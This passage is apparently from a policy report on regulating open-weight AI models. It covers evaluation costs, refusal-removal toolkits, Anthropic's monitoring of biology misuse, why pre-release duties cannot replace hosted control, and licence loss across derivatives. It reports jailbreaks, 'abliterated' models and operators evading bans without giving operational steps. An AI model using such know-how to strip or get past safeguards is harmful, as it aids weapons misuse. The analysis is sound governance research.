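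In the example, this approach would spare most small developers the €1 million test. Evaluators would remove the model's refusals, run a few inexpensive benchmarks and stop if the scores were low. A worrying score would justify the full test. Small firms would get less relief in that case, because the article gives considerable weight to continuing until evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimate.

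Suitable tests may also become more expensive. GLM-5.3 and two leading closed models already score about the same on CyberGym, although the closed models are much better at building exploits. Such a test does little to show which model is more dangerous, so regulators would soon need a harder one.

### What small groups have managed

Small organisations have done some of the work that supposedly only large companies can afford. EleutherAI, a non-profit, built the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* with the UK AI Security Institute. Filtering cost little compared with training. Most of that cost grows with the amount of data, so filtering is much less of a fixed cost than fine-tuning tests are. However, the models were small, and a government institute helped.

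Free testing tools are also available. Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI published the toolkit they used to measure the safety gap. It includes two methods for removing refusals, more than 1,100 dangerous questions and software for scoring the answers. It can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, using that machine for a full day would cost $576. METR released its template for a safety framework into the public domain, so a start-up doesn't have to pay someone to draft one from scratch.

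The toolkit cannot alter a model as large as GLM-5.3. It mainly removes safeguards and does not include the long training in new skills that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. But it covers the cheap first stage that Mougan and colleagues recommend, which is all that most small developers would need.

Lack of money is not a good explanation for today's missing tests either. SemiAnalysis's count of missing safety results covered Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which could pay for the tests in the example many times over.

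### Experts, secrets and government testers

Qualified evaluators are hard to find, even for a developer with money. The code expects evaluators to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, and suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as evidence. Few people know enough about both biological weapons and language models, but OpenAI could call on several of them through SecureBio and its own staff.

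Public tools cannot fully replace these people. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that the most direct test would pair realistic dangerous questions with correct answers from experts, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. A developer with access to a private test would learn more about its model than one that had to rely on public questions.

Classified information also gives an advantage to developers with government contacts. The code accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which use harmless tasks in place of secret ones, but a developer without such contacts cannot easily check how closely the proxy resembles the real threat. Government testers could tell the developer, but they choose which models to examine, and the American review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. That exclusion affects Meta as much as a start-up.

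Under the code, a signatory that cannot find outside evaluators must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If two developers have models with the same scores, the one with better connections could therefore release its model while the other had to hold back. For a small company whose model is near a dangerous level of capability, this may matter more than the cost of compliance.

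### Lowering the cost without lowering the standard

Shared test suites would save each developer the cost of designing its own, but developers would still have to pay to run the tests, a cost that Mougan and colleagues count separately. The main risk is that developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less informative. Using a public suite for first checks and a private one held by evaluators would reduce this risk, though small developers would again need access to the evaluators.

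AI may make some of the routine work cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile reports on the results and watch for incidents. Small developers would benefit most because they have the fewest staff for this work. But an automated evaluator could miss the same danger in every model it tested.

Developers can also reuse results. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku to explain how evidence that one model is safe can carry over to related models. This mostly helps established companies, because the code allows the comparison only with a model the signatory knows well, and a newcomer has no earlier model of its own. A newcomer might use another company's open-weight model, but it would also need enough information about how that company built the model and what safeguards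 it added.

Reuse is less reliable for open-weight models because two models with equal benchmark scores may respond differently to fine-tuning. Comparing the released versions could therefore miss the more dangerous one. Regulators could require developers to compare the models with their refusals removed, which would add little cost.

A duty triggered by capability would match the danger better than one triggered by revenue or compute. Only models that a first check found dangerous would need the full test, whatever the size of the developer. But nobody knows which duties apply until someone has tested the model, so every developer above some very low size would have to pay for the first check. A capability trigger also rewards poor elicitation, because a developer that tests badly may conclude that it has no further duties. The regulator would therefore have to specify the first check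 and repeat it on a sample of models.

A small developer that crossed the capability threshold would still have to pay the costs in the example, which is the strongest argument for publicly funded evaluators. They could employ the scarce experts, hold the private tests and work with classified information. If an assumed 20 small developers a year needed the full set of tests, paying for everything except the paperwork would cost about €29 million a year. However, evaluators with a long queue would probably test the largest companies' models first, delaying small developers, and a government that wanted its own country's models to succeed might press the evaluators to pass a doubtful one.

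## How the cases compare with ongoing control

Publicly funded evaluators could help small developers test a model before release, but neither the evaluators nor the developers could control copies after people downloaded them. How much that matters depends on what companies achieve with their ongoing control over hosted models. Anthropic published unusually detailed evidence on this in September 2026, describing how scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons.

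### What monitoring catches and misses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases from biology. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in these cases intended harm, and much of their work could also lead to vaccines or medicines. The company banned accounts in all five cases, but its filters had restricted the work in only two.

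| Research | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Plans for experiments on bird flu adapted to mammals | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Let Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour |
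| A catalogue of venom toxins and a tool for designing new ones | Let most of the work through |
| Redesign of several toxins by computer | Let most of the work through |

In the chikungunya case, a filter flagged the application in May 2026. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They banned the accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and with governments. The developer of an open-weight model could not have done any of this, because it would never have seen the request.

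Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described, according to *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026). But the operator of one platform regained access within days and used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for targeting air defences while also running a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher's accounts but had no control over the other model.

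The bird flu case is better evidence that blocking works. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only on two older or smaller models, because the filters on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, though it was judging its own product. The filters let the last three cases through largely by design, since they are mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify an expert's intentions, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

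Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition of the same page, also from Anthropic, gives 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, and the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or more fake accounts. Neither total reveals how well monitoring works, because

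detection rate = misuse found ÷ (misuse found + misuse missed)

and the company can count only the misuse it finds.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards institute, covers monitoring more broadly. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, shared too little information about incidents and often could not tell what users intended. Participants also said that many organisations did not check whether people broke their terms of service. These are opinions rather than measured failure rates, but they fit Anthropic's difficulty with expert users. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

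A release-time duty should be compared with a host that blocks much of the most dangerous material, discovers some of the remaining misuse later, and uses what it learns to improve its filters. The duty doesn't have to stop every expert who uses a false identity, because hosts don't stop them all either.

### The five duties against the six functions

The table below shows the situation after publication, when strangers hold copies of the weights. "Partly" means a duty either gives those copies some of the protection a host would have provided, or deals before publication with some dangers a host could have handled later.

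| Duty | Detecting misuse | Telling users apart | Blocking requests | Patching | Withdrawing the model | Learning from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after adversarial fine-tuning | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Partly replaced |
| Tamper resistance | Not replaced | Not replaced | Partly replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced |
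| Removal of hazardous knowledge | Not replaced | Not replaced | Partly replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced |
| Staged or delayed release | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Partly replaced | Partly replaced | Partly replaced |
| Capability threshold | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Not replaced | Partly replaced | Not replaced |

No duty fully replaces any function, and 23 of the 30 entries are "not replaced". These include every entry in the first two columns, because a developer can't detect misuse it never sees or turn away users who don't need its permission.

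Removing hazardous knowledge comes closest to a full replacement. If a model never learned the material, there is no need to infer what a user intends, as there is with a hosted filter. The entry is only "partly" because users can put the missing material back through a prompt or by fine-tuning. Removal also withholds the knowledge from every user, including a vaccine researcher whom a host might have trusted with it.

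"Partly" is a fair entry for tamper resistance because many people run a model exactly as they downloaded it, and its refusals may stop them from misusing it. The entry is still generous, because outside testers have broken nearly every method they tried, and people can also download a copy that somebody else has altered.

A fine-tuning test simulates an incident before release. OpenAI learned which changes made gpt-oss more dangerous, much as a host might from its logs, but not what real attackers would try after release. The test doesn't replace withdrawal, because a developer can get a bad result and publish the model anyway.

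A capability threshold can keep a dangerous model private, which protects people at least as well as withdrawing it after release. But hosts usually withdraw a model because of a fault they discovered after launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and a threshold cannot help with those faults.

Staged release has three entries because a developer can observe real misuse, correct the model and cancel publication during the hosted stages. The benefit depends on how long those stages last and whether the developer is willing to cancel. Z.ai's two weeks, with a publication date already announced, left little time for any of this. Vetted defenders get a head start, but nobody can tell them apart from attackers once everyone can download the weights.

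Combining pre-release duties helps, but even together they may not fully replace ongoing control. For example, the *Deep Ignorance* models with two defences still failed against a combined attack.

### Why a test result becomes outdated

Published weights stay the same, but people find better ways to use them. Tencent's agents added about 15 points to GLM-5.1's score on a vulnerability benchmark, and Z.ai gained 30 points on an exploitation benchmark through further training. These results compare different set-ups rather than tracking one model over time, so they don't give a yearly rate of improvement.

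Better tools also spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had carried out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated was using similar methods, and free software such as PentAGI reproduced much of the supporting tooling. A developer that tested a model with simple tools in 2025 could easily have underestimated what one person could do with it a year later.

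The available training data also improves. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. Attackers could apply the same method to old open weights, using outputs from models that did not exist when the developer tested the weights.

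Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about distillation, and its account includes no scores for the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss also give reason to doubt the warning, since training the model to imitate a precursor of o3 raised its scores on hacking tests by no more than four points. However, that precursor dates from 2025, and imitating a newer model might raise the scores more.

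A developer can estimate how long a test result will remain useful. With *T* for the danger threshold, *S* for the score after the developer's fine-tuning and *g* for the points that outsiders gain each year, the margin lasts for

(*T* − *S*) ÷ *g* years

With the expert score on ProtocolQA as the threshold, gpt-oss's margin of about 26 points would last about five years if its score rose 5 points a year, and less than two years if it rose 15. Real gains are unlikely to be so steady, because one person can publish a better attack for everyone to use.

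Tests of open-weight and hosted models become outdated in the same way, but the host of a model can repeat the test and restrict access if the result is worse. An outdated test of an open-weight model matters most when attackers have no better model to download, either because the model is among the strongest open-weight models or because other developers have started withholding their newer weights.

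### Tracing, platforms and notices

After publication, a developer can still try to trace altered versions of its model, ask hosting platforms to act, and tell users what it permits. All three depend heavily on other people's cooperation.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains why tracing becomes harder. People download a model, alter it, upload the result and let others do the same, and accountability weakens at every step. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026) measured a related loss across 2,142,823 repositories on Hugging Face. Restrictions on use are voluntary notes there, which each person who publishes an altered model has to repeat. Evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps, where each step is one round of modification. The share that survives *n* steps is therefore about

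0.5^(*n* ÷ 1.31)

The share of evidence that remains is 59 percent after one step, 35 percent after two and 20 percent after three. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two steps from the original, so most use probably involves short chains. But even one step loses about two-fifths of the evidence, and download counts do not show where the most harmful copies are.

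Other studies found similar losses in licences, which set the legal terms of use:

- Half of the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family had no licence information, according to *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026). Among 908,449 models with known parents or descendants, 55.46 percent had at least one licence conflict or compliance risk.
- According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), 32,901 of 87,639 fully licensed supply chains, or 37.5 percent, dropped at least one type of licence on the way. In one group, 314 of 321 applications dropped a licence of a type that forbids uses such as surveillance.
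- Licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, so some of these changes probably break the original terms.

Most people who drop a licence may just be careless. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can go further, for example by fine-tuning an image model until its pictures no longer carry recognisable traces of the original. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a company offers a harmful altered model through an API and claims it is the original. An auditor who sees only the outputs must then work out which model produced them. Tse and colleagues point out that users can also remove any labelling of AI-generated content built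 into the weights, which makes it harder to trace an incident back to a model.

A host's statement about which model it runs may also be unreliable. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but if its claim is true, a regulator that relied on hosts to report which open-weight models they run would need a way to check their reports.

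Hosting platforms can remove altered models, but people can still easily find ones that no longer refuse requests. CBS News reports that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the term for these models, returns more than 8,000 models. Some will be versions of the same model, and researchers have legitimate uses for them. A platform could find most of them with the same search, but it needs a rule for deciding which ones to remove. It could start with altered copies of models that had reached a dangerous level of capability.

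Outsiders can also report faults, but the developer may do nothing about them. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, until the model gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot, the model's developer, but had received no reply when the article appeared.

Notices mainly help users who want to follow the rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2 percent had fields about safety, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy. Popular models were no better documented than the others.

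Those policies are also hard to enforce. Of the 500 models, 61.4 percent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights and leave little room for separate restrictions. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that users see only as a link, and they have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Developers could write the restrictions into a licence designed for open weights, as Meta does for Llama. This would give them a better legal case against a company that openly broke the rules.

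### Who judges the evidence and what follows a failure

The laws, policies and proposals differ more in what they disclose than in who makes the decision.

| Case | Who judges the evidence | What outsiders see | What happens if a model fails before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, with yearly outside audits of compliance | A version of the safety protocol, and audit reports | The developer may not release it |
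| SB 53 | The developer | A summary of its risk assessments | The developer follows its own plan; the law does not forbid release |
| EU code | The developer, normally after outside evaluation | The AI Office receives a detailed report | The developer adds safeguards or withholds it |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | An internal group, after outside advice on the method | Test scores, but not the thresholds for High capability | A hosted release would still have been possible |
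| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, with selected security partners | Capability scores, but no results from its safety assessments | Z.ai stated no result that would stop release |
| DeepSeek's policy | An internal committee | The policy does not require DeepSeek to publish its safety margin | DeepSeek pauses release, changes the version or removes the capability |
| Manhattan Institute plan | An independent evaluator | Not specified | Not specified |

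In every case that took effect, outsiders could advise the developer, audit it or receive its report, but the developer made the final decision to publish. Only the Manhattan Institute's plan makes an outside evaluator's approval a condition of release.

OpenAI disclosed the most to the public about its tests. Under the EU's code, the AI Office can ask for more detail than a company would publish, but users and independent researchers may not see the reasoning. A developer could publish its thresholds, test methods and scores before release while withholding dangerous questions and answers. This would let outsiders object before anyone downloaded the weights.

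If a model proves dangerous after publication, the cases hardly differ, because any developer can only take down its own files, warn users and offer a safer version.
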